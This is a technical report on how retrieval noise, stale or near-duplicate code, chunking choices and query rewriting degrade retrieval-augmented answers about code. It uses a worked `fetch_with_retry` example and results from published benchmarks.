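# Retrieval noise and semantic drift in retrieval-augmented generation for code and documentation

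## How retrieval-augmented answers are built and where noise enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question, and software adds those passages to the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patrick Lewis and colleagues popularised the name RAG in 2020. The method suits software work because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it knows from training, stops at the end of training and rarely covers a company's private code. Wu, Xiong and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) that updating a searchable collection is also far cheaper than retraining a model. According to *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), the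 collection for code generation is usually the project's whole code base, which gives the model access to files other than the one it is editing.

The search does not always return the passages needed to answer the question. Retrieval noise is any passage in the prompt that does not help answer the question, regardless of why the search returned it.

### From repository to answer

Suppose a developer new to a project asks a coding assistant how to make the helper function `fetch_with_retry` give up after three attempts. The current definition begins `def fetch_with_retry(url, *, max_attempts=5)`, so the correct answer is `fetch_with_retry(url, max_attempts=3)`. Several programs must run before the assistant can write that line.

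Before a question arrives, an indexing program splits the repository's files into chunks. Chunks are short partly because long texts take more computation to process, and partly because a chunk is easier to match if it holds one idea. Wu and colleagues suggest about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summarising long documents, but they find no general rule. The indexer in GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* parses each file and splits it at function and class definitions. If it finds none, it splits at line breaks, up to a maximum size. A bad cut can produce noise. If the boundary falls between the first line of `fetch_with_retry` and the comment below it, the chunk with the comment describes giving up after repeated failures but doesn't include the argument's name.

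The program then builds an index, a data structure that makes the chunks quick to search. Keyword search needs an index of words. Its standard scoring formula, BM25, rates a chunk by the words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if few chunks contain it, and each repetition adds less than the one before. BM25 also corrects for length, so that long chunks don't win just by containing more words. Embedding search instead uses a neural network to turn every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in a sample configuration from GitLab). The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The same kind of network turns the query into a vector, and the score of a chunk *d* for a query *q* is commonly the dot product of the two vectors, *s(q, d)* = **q** · **d**. Some products use both methods, such as the code search that Microsoft describes in *Improving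 Codebase Awareness in Visual Studio Chat* (2025).

Each method can fail differently on the developer's question. BM25 favours any chunk that contains the rare string `fetch_with_retry`, including an old changelog entry. Embedding search favours anything about retrying network operations, including a neighbouring function called `upload_with_retry`. The index may also lag behind the code. GitLab re-indexes changed files when someone merges code into the default branch, so the index does not yet include edits on unmerged branches. GitHub typically updates its index within seconds of a new conversation, which reduces this lag.

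The search returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, a rule known as top-*k*. GitLab's sample query retrieves ten. Because the rule selects by rank rather than quality, a plain top-10 search still returns ten chunks when the repository holds only two useful ones, so at least eight of the results are noise. Some systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that rescores the first results against the query before the final cut.

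Finally, software assembles the prompt. In the layout that Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used for their experiments, the instruction comes first, the passages follow, and the question stands at the end. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the last step as

$$\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q),$$

where *I* is the instruction, *q* the question, *S<sub>q</sub>* the set of retrieved passages and *ŷ* the answer. Nothing in the expression marks one member of *S<sub>q</sub>* as more trustworthy than another; the model has to work that out from the text. It can fail even without noise. Cuconasu and colleagues show a prompt whose only passage states that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian. Asked who owned the ship before Han Solo, the model answered "Han Solo". A wrong answer from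 a RAG system is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bad search.

Many coding assistants now search more than once. An agent, here a language model that runs tools in a loop, may search, read a file, and search again with a better term. It often uses grep, a tool that lists every line matching an exact string or pattern and needs no index of meanings. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compares an agent that queries a prebuilt vector index with one that explores the files directly and delegates some of the reading to sub-agents. The index supplies compact passages but can fragment code and return similar but irrelevant pieces. Direct exploration keeps the code in its original structure but can add a lot of raw output. Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* warns that every match from a text search enters the conversation, even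 if the agent never opens the file, and that logs or generated files can fill the available space.

The industry has not settled on one design. GitHub added embedding search to its coding agent in March 2026 and reported in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that tasks took 2% less time with no change in quality. The code editor Cursor moved away from embedding search. When the user Alphayellowcat asked *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* on its forum, staff replied that models had become so good with grep that embedding search no longer helped meaningfully. Another user objected that grep needs a search term, which a developer may not have if they know the concept but not the name. Staff answered that the agent tries several candidate terms in parallel. That may well find the code, but each wrong guess can also bring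 matches into the prompt.

### Gold, distracting, random and stale passages

Most experiments on noise sort passages by their relation to the question, and later work has largely kept the categories that Cuconasu and colleagues set out. The gold passage is known to contain the correct answer. Other passages that contain the answer are relevant but not gold. A distracting passage is on a similar topic to the question but does not support the correct answer and may mislead. In their example, a search for the colour of Napoleon's horse returns a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse. A random passage has nothing to do with the question. Code adds a further type, the stale passage, which was once correct but describes an earlier version of the code or documentation.

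| Passage | Code in the developer's repository | Call a model might copy from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `def fetch_with_retry(url, *, max_attempts=5)` | `fetch_with_retry(url, max_attempts=3)`, which is correct |
| Distracting | `def upload_with_retry(path, tries=5)` | `fetch_with_retry(url, tries=3)`, which fails |
| Random | `def format_invoice_date(day)` | none |
| Stale | `def fetch_with_retry(url, retries=5)`, from before a renaming | `fetch_with_retry(url, retries=3)`, which fails |

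A stale passage also fits the definition of a distracting one, but it deserves its own name because it is so hard to recognize from its text. It has the right function name and comes from the right project, and is wrong only in being out of date. Distracting code can be nearly as hard to spot. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a case in which the function to be written, `iteratepath`, needed the plain components of a path, while the similar-looking function `parts` encodes representations of paths.

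Researchers agree more on these labels than on how to apply them. Cuconasu and colleagues in practice count any high-ranking passage without the answer as distracting, and they draw random passages from about 21 million Wikipedia passages. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) keep those rules to repeat the experiments. Yeh and Li instead used another language model, GPT-5, to identify distracting passages, and took their random passages from the search results for a different question. They also count a passage as relevant if it supports only part of the answer. A passage that describes what `max_attempts` does without showing the full call would be relevant under their definition but possibly distracting under the older rule, so figures from different studies are not strictly comparable.

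The noise described here is accidental. Text that an attacker plants for a model to retrieve and act on is a different problem, because the attacker chose the wording to cause harm.

Retrieval precision and recall describe how much noise a search lets through. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that are retrieved. Suppose a repository holds two relevant chunks, the definition of `fetch_with_retry` and a test that calls it. A search that returns five chunks, including the definition but not the test, has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1/2. If the search instead returns twenty chunks, including both relevant ones, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 1/10. Neither measure describes the answer, unlike faithfulness, which is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. An answer copied from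 a stale passage can still be perfectly faithful.

### Three meanings of "semantic drift"

Semantic drift often refers to the harm that noise does to an answer, but researchers also use the term for other things.

Noise can enter through the query. Older search engines used pseudo-relevance feedback, which assumes the top results are relevant and adds words from them to the query. If those results are off topic, the next search moves further from what the user wanted, a problem called query drift. *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) traces the study of query drift to this technique and notes that the problem has returned in systems that search repeatedly and append what they find. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) describes the same danger when a language model produces many versions of a query. Its reranker always evaluates passages against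 the original query.

Rewriting a query even once can change its meaning. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a person who had left an employer three years earlier asked about recovering contributions to a housing fund. The model turned this into a query about time limits on withdrawals after resignation, and the search returned standard withdrawal procedures. The effect of rewriting varies across questions. Of the 648 finance questions tested in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting worsened the ranking of results for 225, improved it for 122 and made no real difference for 301.

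Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, compared the chains of searches that a model ran for a question and for a human paraphrase of it. One example of what they call "semantic drift" began with a question about which of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director born earlier. The first two searches were almost identical for both wordings. By the fourth, the paraphrase had led the model to look for the director of a Korean film, the similarity between the paired searches had dropped to 0.13, and the results contained none of the needed evidence.

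Another use of the term concerns long texts, and has no necessary connection with retrieval. Writers on question generation and story generation had mentioned semantic drift, or topic shift, in passing, and others had applied the name to the decline of generated text as it grows longer. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, gave it a definition (text diverging from the subject that the prompt sets, with growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness) and a way to measure it. Their method breaks a text into *N* single facts and labels each fact *s<sub>i</sub>* as 1 if a knowledge source supports it and 0 if not. The drift score is

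$$SD = \max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}(1-s_i)\right].$$

The score uses the point *k* that best divides the text into a correct part followed by an incorrect part. It is the average of the share of correct facts before *k* and the share of incorrect facts after it. Another parameter excludes splits too close to either end. If 88% of the facts before the split are correct and 78% of those after it are incorrect, the score is 0.83. A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come before all its incorrect ones.

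Spataru and colleagues had LLaMa2-70B, an open model from 2023, write biographies of 500 people. The average drift score was 0.78, or 0.8 excluding texts that were wholly right or wholly wrong. Six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.80. These averages overstate the drift because the formula picks the best split, so even shuffled facts tend to score somewhat above 0.5. A test against random orderings provides better evidence, finding significant drift in more than 40% of LLaMa2-70B's texts. One simple rule for stopping early raised the share of correct facts from 45% to 58%, but cut the average text from 44 facts to 14. Calling an outside question-answering tool once during writing, to try to correct the drift, left accuracy at 44%.

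In the remaining sense of drift, which matters most for retrieval noise, context in the prompt pulls the answer away from the question. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) reports a similar effect, linking irrelevant context to off-topic errors in the output. In the same experiments, changes inside the model were larger on average with relevant context than with irrelevant context, so a large internal change does not prove that the answer has drifted from the question.

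From here on, semantic drift means only this last sense, the movement of an answer's meaning away from what the question and the correct evidence support. Query drift is the loss or change of the user's intent in a rewritten or extended query. Representation drift is the distance between a model's internal state with a passage in the prompt and its state with the question alone. The decline that Spataru and colleagues measured can add to semantic drift in a long answer, but it can also occur without a retrieved passage.

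### Lost evidence and steered answers

Noise can harm an answer by taking the place of evidence. Suppose the developer's assistant keeps only three chunks, and the stale definition, `upload_with_retry` and a changelog entry all outrank the current definition. `max_attempts` then never reaches the model. The model can also copy something wrong from the noise, such as `retries=3`.

Missing evidence and stale evidence produce different errors. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 cases in which a helper function's arguments had changed. With no retrieved code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for code, had to guess how to call the function. Only one completion matched the current form of the call, and none used the old form. With only the stale definition in the prompt, the model wrote the old call in 15 of the 17 cases.

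Noisy passages can steer a model's answer even when the right passage is present. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B one relevant passage, then the same kind of passage mixed with three distracting ones. On Natural Questions items that the model could not answer unaided, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 47.8%. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant passages to the ten from an ordinary search. Accuracy dropped sharply for most RAG methods on two of three test sets and held on the third, where the model already did well without retrieval. Displacement cannot explain these losses, though some of the loss may come from the longer prompt rather than the content of the added passages.

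This makes *k* hard to set. If the current definition of `fetch_with_retry` ranks fourth, raising *k* from three to ten brings it into the prompt, along with six more chunks that may each contain a different name for the argument.

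## How searches over code and documentation fetch the wrong passages

When a search ranks the current definition of `fetch_with_retry` only fourth, the indexer may have split the file badly, the search may have scored the chunks badly, or the query may no longer match the developer's question. The indexer splits the file before anyone asks a question.

### Chunks that are too small or too mixed

A search can return only the chunks that the indexer made. If the indexer puts the signature of `fetch_with_retry` and its body in separate chunks, the model may receive the body, which uses `max_attempts`, without the signature that shows `max_attempts` is an argument.

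Larger chunks avoid such cuts but mix more topics. Each chunk has only one vector, so unrelated lines move that vector away from the part that answers the question. Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on web text in *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts*. They took short passages that each answered a search query, padded them with text from other web pages, and tested whether six embedding models could still find them among 200,000 documents. They scored the models with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when the right document comes first.

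BGE small, a model with 33 million parameters, scored 77.7 on the clean passages and 74.9 on 300-token documents that opened with the answer and continued on a related topic. The score fell to 33.9 when the text after the answer was unrelated, and to 7.9 when the unrelated text came first. A model more than 200 times larger did better but still dropped from 83.0 to 37.4 in 500-token documents with unrelated text after the answer. A file of miscellaneous helpers, with a retry function next to a date formatter, has a somewhat similar structure. But functions in one project usually share more vocabulary than random web pages do, so the losses for code are probably smaller.

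Developers get conflicting advice about where to cut. Google recommends natural boundaries such as functions and classes, while Mistral AI's code embedding model defaults to overlapping windows of 3,000 characters. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared four methods under controlled conditions:

- Function chunking makes each function, with its body, a chunk.
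- Declaration chunking keeps class headers, fields and signatures and drops the bodies.
- A sliding window cuts the file into overlapping pieces of fixed size and ignores syntax.
- cAST splits large units of the syntax tree and merges small neighbours until the chunks are of similar size.

They combined these methods with four retrievers, five language models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, and nine settings for chunk size and prompt space. Not every model ran on both benchmarks, which left 864 combinations. The task was to complete code in one file using chunks from other files. The score was exact match, the share of completions identical to the original code.

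| Chunking method | RepoEval, API calls (%) | RepoEval, single lines (%) | CrossCodeEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 46.2 | 56.9 | 28.4 |
| cAST | 45.9 | 56.5 | 28.2 |
| Declaration | 45.9 | 54.8 | 27.7 |
| Function | 42.3 | 51.3 | 24.2 |
| No retrieval | 34.1 | 43.8 | 9.1 |

Function chunking, the most intuitive choice, performed worst with every retriever and every model, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test on Java. They give two reasons. Most functions are short, so ten of them often leave part of the prompt space empty. The method also discards code outside functions, such as a constant listing which network errors should trigger a retry. Empty space can't be the whole explanation, because function chunking still trailed at smaller prompt limits that the functions did fill.

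Declaration chunking did surprisingly well even though it discards every function body. A model often needs little more than a function's signature to complete a call to it from another file. Explaining to a developer why a function fails requires the body, so the ranking of chunking methods for code completion may not hold for question answering.

*Practical Code RAG at Scale* (Galimzyanov, Kolomyttseva and Bogomolov, 2025) found that splitting code by line count matched or slightly beat splitting it by syntax. Chunks of 32 to 64 lines worked best when the prompt had room for under 4,000 tokens, and whole files became competitive at 16,000.

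In the study by Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens also improved scores by up to 4.2 points, even though the extra chunks ranked lower. The researchers did not measure retrieval precision. The models may have used the lower-ranked chunks, or the larger prompt may have been more likely to include one good chunk.

### Two scores and a query that divides them

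BM25 gives a chunk *d* the following score for a query *q*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)},$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right).$$

Here *f(t, d)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the chunk, |*d*| is the chunk's length and *L* is the average chunk length. *N* is the number of chunks in the index, and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain *t*. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> sets how soon repetitions stop adding to the score, and *b* sets how much the chunk's length affects it. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026), a benchmark for code search, uses *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75.

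Embedding search commonly uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}.$$

It depends only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose the developer searches an index of 1,000 chunks for "limit fetch_with_retry". Three chunks contain the function's name and 60 contain the word "limit". The current definition matches only on the name, and the chunk for `upload_with_retry` matches only on "limit", which appears in its opening comment, "Limit how often a failed transfer repeats". If both chunks are of average length and each match occurs once, the long fraction in the formula equals 1, so each score is the IDF of the matching term. The definition scores ln(1 + 997.5/3.5) = 5.66 and the upload function scores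 ln(1 + 940.5/60.5) = 2.81, so BM25 ranks the right chunk first.

Now suppose that an embedding model produces the vectors (3, 4) for the query, (12, 5) for the definition and (5, 12) for the upload function. These numbers are invented, and real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The cosine similarity to the query is 56/65 = 0.86 for the definition and 63/65 = 0.97 for the upload function, so the search ranks the wrong chunk first. This could happen in practice because the comment resembles the request, while a bare signature contains no words about limits.

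A different query would reverse the result. A developer who doesn't know the function's name might type "stop a download that keeps failing". If the definition contains none of those words, BM25 scores it 0, but an embedding model may still place the query and the definition close together.

### Names, near-copies and deprecated code

Embedding models, which are meant to capture meaning, rely heavily on names when they process code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, collected 1,245 pairs of descriptions and C or C++ functions, then renamed everything in the code, which does not change what a function does. For functions that used the project's own data types, Voyage-code-3 ranked the right one first for 86% of descriptions with the original names, 68% with neutral placeholders such as `func_a`, and 57% with random names. OpenAI's large text embedding model fell from 72% to 25%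 and then 19%. Both models date from 2024. Training two other models further on renamed code did not close the gap.

BM25 ranked the right function first for at most about 10% of the descriptions, even with the original names. The test was unfair to keyword search because Wang and colleagues had told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out identifiers.

Relying on names causes few problems when each name is distinctive, but many projects define `close`, `parse` or `run` in dozens of places. BM25 gives such common words little weight, so it ranks the candidates mainly by the other words in the query. An embedding model also has trouble distinguishing these functions if their bodies are similar.

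Near-duplicate functions are harder still, because they share names and almost all their code. Kapoor and Khan wrote 939 Python tasks, each with one correct function and up to four copies, each with one deliberate bug, such as a wrong comparison. Tests confirmed that the originals worked and the copies failed. With no faulty copies in the collection, the best embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked the correct function first for 99.3% of tasks. Adding one faulty copy per task lowered that to 67.8%, and adding all of them lowered it to 33.1%. Picking at random among the correct function and its copies would give 50% and about 20%, so the model did only moderately better than chance at telling working code from broken code.

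In one example, a search using the description of the function `lowest_set_bit` ranked three broken versions above the correct one. The size of the edit made no meaningful difference. BM25 ranked the correct function first for only 5.8% of tasks and in the top ten for 42%, a lower share than any embedding model reached.

The correct function was always among Gemini's first ten results. An assistant that passes all ten to the language model therefore gives it the right code, but usually alongside broken copies. Kapoor and Khan did not measure how often real projects contain such copies. They point to plausible causes, including utilities that developers copied and then changed, failed attempts that an agent saved, and indexes of old commits. Earlier research they cite found inconsistent changes in about half of the groups of copied code examined.

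Deprecated utilities cause trouble for a similar reason. In the worked example, an old copy of `fetch_with_retry` with the argument `retries` also contains the function's name. If it is the same length as the current definition, BM25 gives it the same score, 5.66. Neither BM25 nor cosine similarity accounts for whether code is current.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, list outdated and duplicate entries among the sources of noise in an index. They also observe that splitting documents into chunks removes context about when a statement was valid. For instance, a deprecation notice at the top of a module may end up in a different chunk from the function it warns about. They recommend storing dates or versions with each chunk so that the search can filter on them. None of the benchmarks above measures how often a search returns deprecated code, so the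 size of this problem is uncertain.

### When keywords beat embeddings

In *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concluded that the choice of search method can matter more than the choice of language model. They varied one part of a RAG system at a time on three kinds of task. They tested code generation on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with tests, and repair on 300 faulty programs from DebugBench. They tested summarisation on 100 long Python functions, both as written and with the names of functions, classes and variables replaced by placeholders.

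The study compared BM25, six embedding models, and a combination of BM25 and embedding search. The six language models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and two versions of Qwen2.5, none of which is among the strongest now. The scores below are pass rates for one attempt per task, with three retrieved passages supplied and harder problems given more weight.

| Passages in the prompt | APPS | DebugBench |
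|---|---|---|
| None | 15.18 | 64.03 |
| BM25 | 38.00 | 76.53 |
| Granite (278 million parameters) | 35.63 | 74.44 |
| GTE (305 million) | 34.45 | 76.37 |
| BGE (1.3 billion, the largest embedding model) | 25.82 | 68.13 |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 33.54 | 75.04 |
| Oracle passages | 55.99 | 70.01 |

Every retrieval method beat no retrieval on both repair and APPS. BM25 scored higher than every embedding model, by less than a point on repair and by more than two on APPS. The largest embedding model scored lowest of the retrieval methods on both. The oracle passages are meant to represent the best that retrieval could supply. On APPS, their lead over BM25 shows how much even BM25 missed, but on repair BM25 scored higher than they did. Retrieval made almost no difference to summaries of ordinary code.

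The combined method did worse than expected on APPS, perhaps because of how it scores passages. It adds up 1/(60 + *r*) for a passage's rank *r* in each list. A passage that BM25 ranks first and the embedding model ranks twentieth scores 0.029, while one that both rank third scores 0.032. If BM25 is right and the embedding model is wrong, the combination can therefore push the good passage down.

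Ke and colleagues suggest that embedding models lose on APPS because of "semantic drift", by which they mean fetching code that is similar in concept but incompatible in syntax. They do not measure this. Their description also fits the retrieval of distracting passages, which may or may not change the meaning of an answer.

Their collection also differs from a company's repository. It held about 233,000 documents, including Stack Overflow posts, library documentation and solved programming problems. On APPS, 84% of the retrieved passages came from a set of programming-contest problems, so the test is more like looking up a similar solved exercise than finding one function in a project. The researchers removed documents containing exact copies of test solutions, but near-copies could have remained. They also checked the result on 100 problems from after January 2025, too recent for the language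 models to have seen in training, and BM25 again came first.

Galimzyanov and colleagues got a different result with Long Code Arena, a set of tests built from real repositories. BM25 clearly did best when the query was code and the task was to write the next line. With room for about 4,000 tokens of retrieved text, it led to an exact match 55% of the time, against 39% for the embedding model E5-large. The best embeddings did better than BM25 when the query was a bug report in ordinary language and the task was to rank files by how likely they were to need a fix. Voyage's code model had a mean nDCG of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BM25 had 0.57.

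BM25 outperformed embeddings on APPS even though the queries there are also natural language, so the results can't be explained simply by keywords suiting code and embeddings suiting natural language. Differences in wording may explain them. A contest problem shares formal vocabulary with other contest problems, while a user who reports a bug describes what went wrong on the screen and may not know any identifiers.

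The studies also differ in the quality of their embedding models. In Long Code Arena, E5-large beat BM25 only narrowly on bug reports, by 0.59 to 0.57, and lost to it on Python projects. Voyage's commercial models clearly beat BM25, but Ke and colleagues tested nothing comparable. Long Code Arena also scored only the ranking of files for bug reports, so it does not show that the better ranking would have led to better fixes.

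The choice of retriever may matter less when the prompt can hold more passages. In the chunking experiments, which allowed up to ten chunks, switching retrievers changed exact match on RepoEval by at most 1.11 points. BM25 scored slightly higher in most of those comparisons and slightly lower on CrossCodeEval. With only three passages, as on APPS, one bad ranking is more likely to exclude the evidence.

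### Query drift

These comparisons all use the user's own query, but many systems first have a language model rewrite it to add synonyms or remove clutter. Suppose the assistant turns "make fetch_with_retry give up after three attempts" into "configure a retry limit for network transfers". The new query is on topic but omits `fetch_with_retry`, the one rare word that identified the function. The definition of `upload_with_retry` now matches at least as well as the correct one. If the assistant then adds this first result to its query and searches again, the query also contains "upload" and `tries`, so the search favours code about uploads. Each step looks reasonable given the one before it, but the assistant never checks the results against the original question.

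Ke and colleagues tested two kinds of query rewriting, each with DeepSeek-V3 and with GPT-4o. One shortened the problem to its main terms. The other expanded it with input formats, special cases and a sketch of a solution. On APPS, whose problem statements were already precise, every rewrite lowered the score, the worst by more than two fifths. The original wording scored 38.36, the shortened queries 27.91 and 25.81, and the expanded ones 33.72 and 22.04.

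Lost intent may not be the only cause. In another condition, the researchers attached a known correct solution to the original query. This should not change the query's intent, yet the score fell to 31.45. The length of the added text can itself do harm. BM25 raises a chunk's score for every added query word the chunk contains, and the expanded queries were on average 987 tokens longer. An embedding model has to fit the extra text into the same single vector.

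Rewriting the query helped when the original was poor. For the Python functions with placeholder names, the search used the code itself as the query. The score measured how similar the resulting summary was to a reference summary. The original query scored 74.50, slightly below the model's 75.24 without retrieval. Expanding the query with DeepSeek-V3 raised the score to 80.38, and shortening it raised the score to 80.21. A rewritten query that guesses what `func_1` does at least gives the search some meaningful words to match.

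Searching with several rewrites of a query can still bring in irrelevant passages. *When More Reformulations Hurt* reports that on a standard web search test, the first few rewrites from a language model raised recall within the top 100 results, but further ones steadily lowered it because passages from off-topic rewrites displaced relevant ones. Common methods of merging the results give every version of the query equal weight. The paper proposes learning a weight for each rewrite from a reranker's scores, so that a rewrite that keeps fetching irrelevant passages counts for less.

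When a system searches repeatedly, an error at one step can mislead the next search. RepoCoder, a code completion system, drafts a completion, uses the draft to search again for similar code, and then writes a new completion. If the draft is wrong, the second search can return code that resembles the mistake. *ICR* (2025) describes a similar problem in conversational search, where a model asks clarifying questions and rewrites the query after each one. A badly chosen early question can lead to a final query that contradicts what the user wanted.

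An older experiment isolates the effect of adding results to the query. Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2020), in *Unsupervised Alignment-based Iterative Evidence Retrieval for Multi-hop Question Answering*, built AIR, a system for questions that need evidence from several sentences. After each search, AIR removes from the query the words that the retrieved sentences already cover, so the next search targets what is missing. It adds words from earlier results only when very few of the original words remain. For comparison, the researchers built an uncontrolled version that appended every retrieved sentence to the query. They called the resulting problem semantic drift, which is query drift in this report's terms.

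They scored the selected sentences by F1, which combines precision and recall. With two sentences, a single search with the original query scored 58.8 and the uncontrolled version scored 54.1. With five, the scores were 48.4 and 46.0. Both fell because few questions need five sentences, so the effect of drift is the gap between the two methods, not the decline in their scores. That gap narrowed from 4.7 points to 2.4 as sentences were added, but in a parallel test that matched exact words, it widened from 2.5 to 3.7. The experiment shows that appending results does harm, but it is unclear whether the harm builds up with each round. AIR itself, which also decided when to stop, scored 64.2, so repeated searching can help if something controls the query.

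Newer systems keep using the user's original query as they search. *Fishing for Answers* found that letting a model search repeatedly helped with complex questions but slightly hurt simple ones. Running the original query alongside the rewritten one in the first round improved results on the two easiest levels of question by 3.5% each. *ADORE* (2026) and *Seek* (2026) have a model write imaginary passages to guide each new search, then judge the results against the original query. That check can reject off-topic passages, but it is less likely to reject a deprecated function or a near-copy with a bug, because these may match the original query as well as the correct code does.

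## Which irrelevant passages do the most harm

Even a good search puts some wrong passages in the prompt, and some do far more harm than others. Suppose a programmer asks how to call `fetch_with_retry`, and the search returns an old definition of it and a function that formats invoice dates. Retrieval precision counts each as one mistake. A language model will probably ignore the date function, but it may well copy an argument name from the old definition.

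### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this difference into a number. They give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer only from the passage or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. Because the passage is irrelevant, "NO-RESPONSE" is always the correct output. The distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the probability that the model writes something else:

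$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers. If the developer's assistant abstains with probability 0.97 when it sees `format_invoice_date` and 0.15 when it sees `upload_with_retry`, the two functions have distracting effects of 0.03 and 0.85. (These probabilities are invented.)

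At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers write "NO-RESPONSE" in the prompt where the answer belongs, run the model over the prompt once without generating any text, and read off the probability it gave the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". Estimating the same probability from written answers would take many runs for each passage.

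With this shortcut, a model that begins "The passage does not mention" counts as distracted, even though it has in effect abstained. The score also depends on whether the model follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, scored near 1 on most passages, and the researchers found that it often ignored the instruction to abstain.

The score also cannot distinguish an answer taken from the passage from one the model remembers from training. If the model learned the current definition of `fetch_with_retry` in training, it might write the correct call despite the irrelevant passage, and the distracting effect would be high even though the passage had no influence. The prompt forbids answering from memory, but models may do so anyway. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would raise the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so the scores would still rank those passages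 correctly. This argument is weaker for the fixed thresholds they also use, which label a passage "hard" above 0.8 and "weak" below 0.2. If a model knows an answer well, several harmless passages could be labeled "hard". Comparing the model's answers with and without the passage would account for memory more directly, but it would require generating and grading those answers.

### What distracting passages have in common

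The researchers used 4,700 general-knowledge questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They scored passages with seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Before scoring, they removed any passage that contained the reference answer or that a separate model judged to imply it.

Some irrelevant passages came from an embedding search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker. Others came from a modified search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector, which favours text close to the question but far from its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, in four styles. For each question, the researchers took one passage from each source and checked which distracted Llama-3.1-8B most. The shares below add up to more than 100% because sources could tie for most distracting.

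| Source of the irrelevant passage | Questions for which it was the most distracting (%) |
|---|---|
| Embedding search with reranker | 52.0 |
| Embedding search alone | 41.3 |
| Answer-avoiding search with reranker | 35.1 |
| Written: mentions a wrong answer and denies it | 27.2 |
| Written: offers a wrong answer as a possibility | 24.3 |
| Answer-avoiding search alone | 21.5 |
| Written: gives another answer for a hypothetical case | 18.8 |
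| Written: covers a related topic only | 12.4 |

Ordinary search results distracted the model more often than passages written to distract it. Among the written passages, those on a related topic did the least harm, such as a passage about the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth. Passages that mentioned a wrong answer to the question were more distracting, even when they denied it. A changelog line such as "`retries` is no longer accepted" also mentions a wrong answer while denying it, so it might lead a model to use `retries`, but the experiments did not include code or documentation.

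Passages that contain a wrong answer are also harder to filter out. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models that judged each document's relevance easily distinguished the evidence from passages that belonged to other questions, but they had more trouble with generated passages that contained a plausible wrong answer.

The same passages tend to distract different models. Amiraz and colleagues compared each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both models rank the passages in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, and all those below 0.58 involved Falcon-3-3B, which often failed to follow the instruction. The researchers conclude that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of a passage and depends little on the model.

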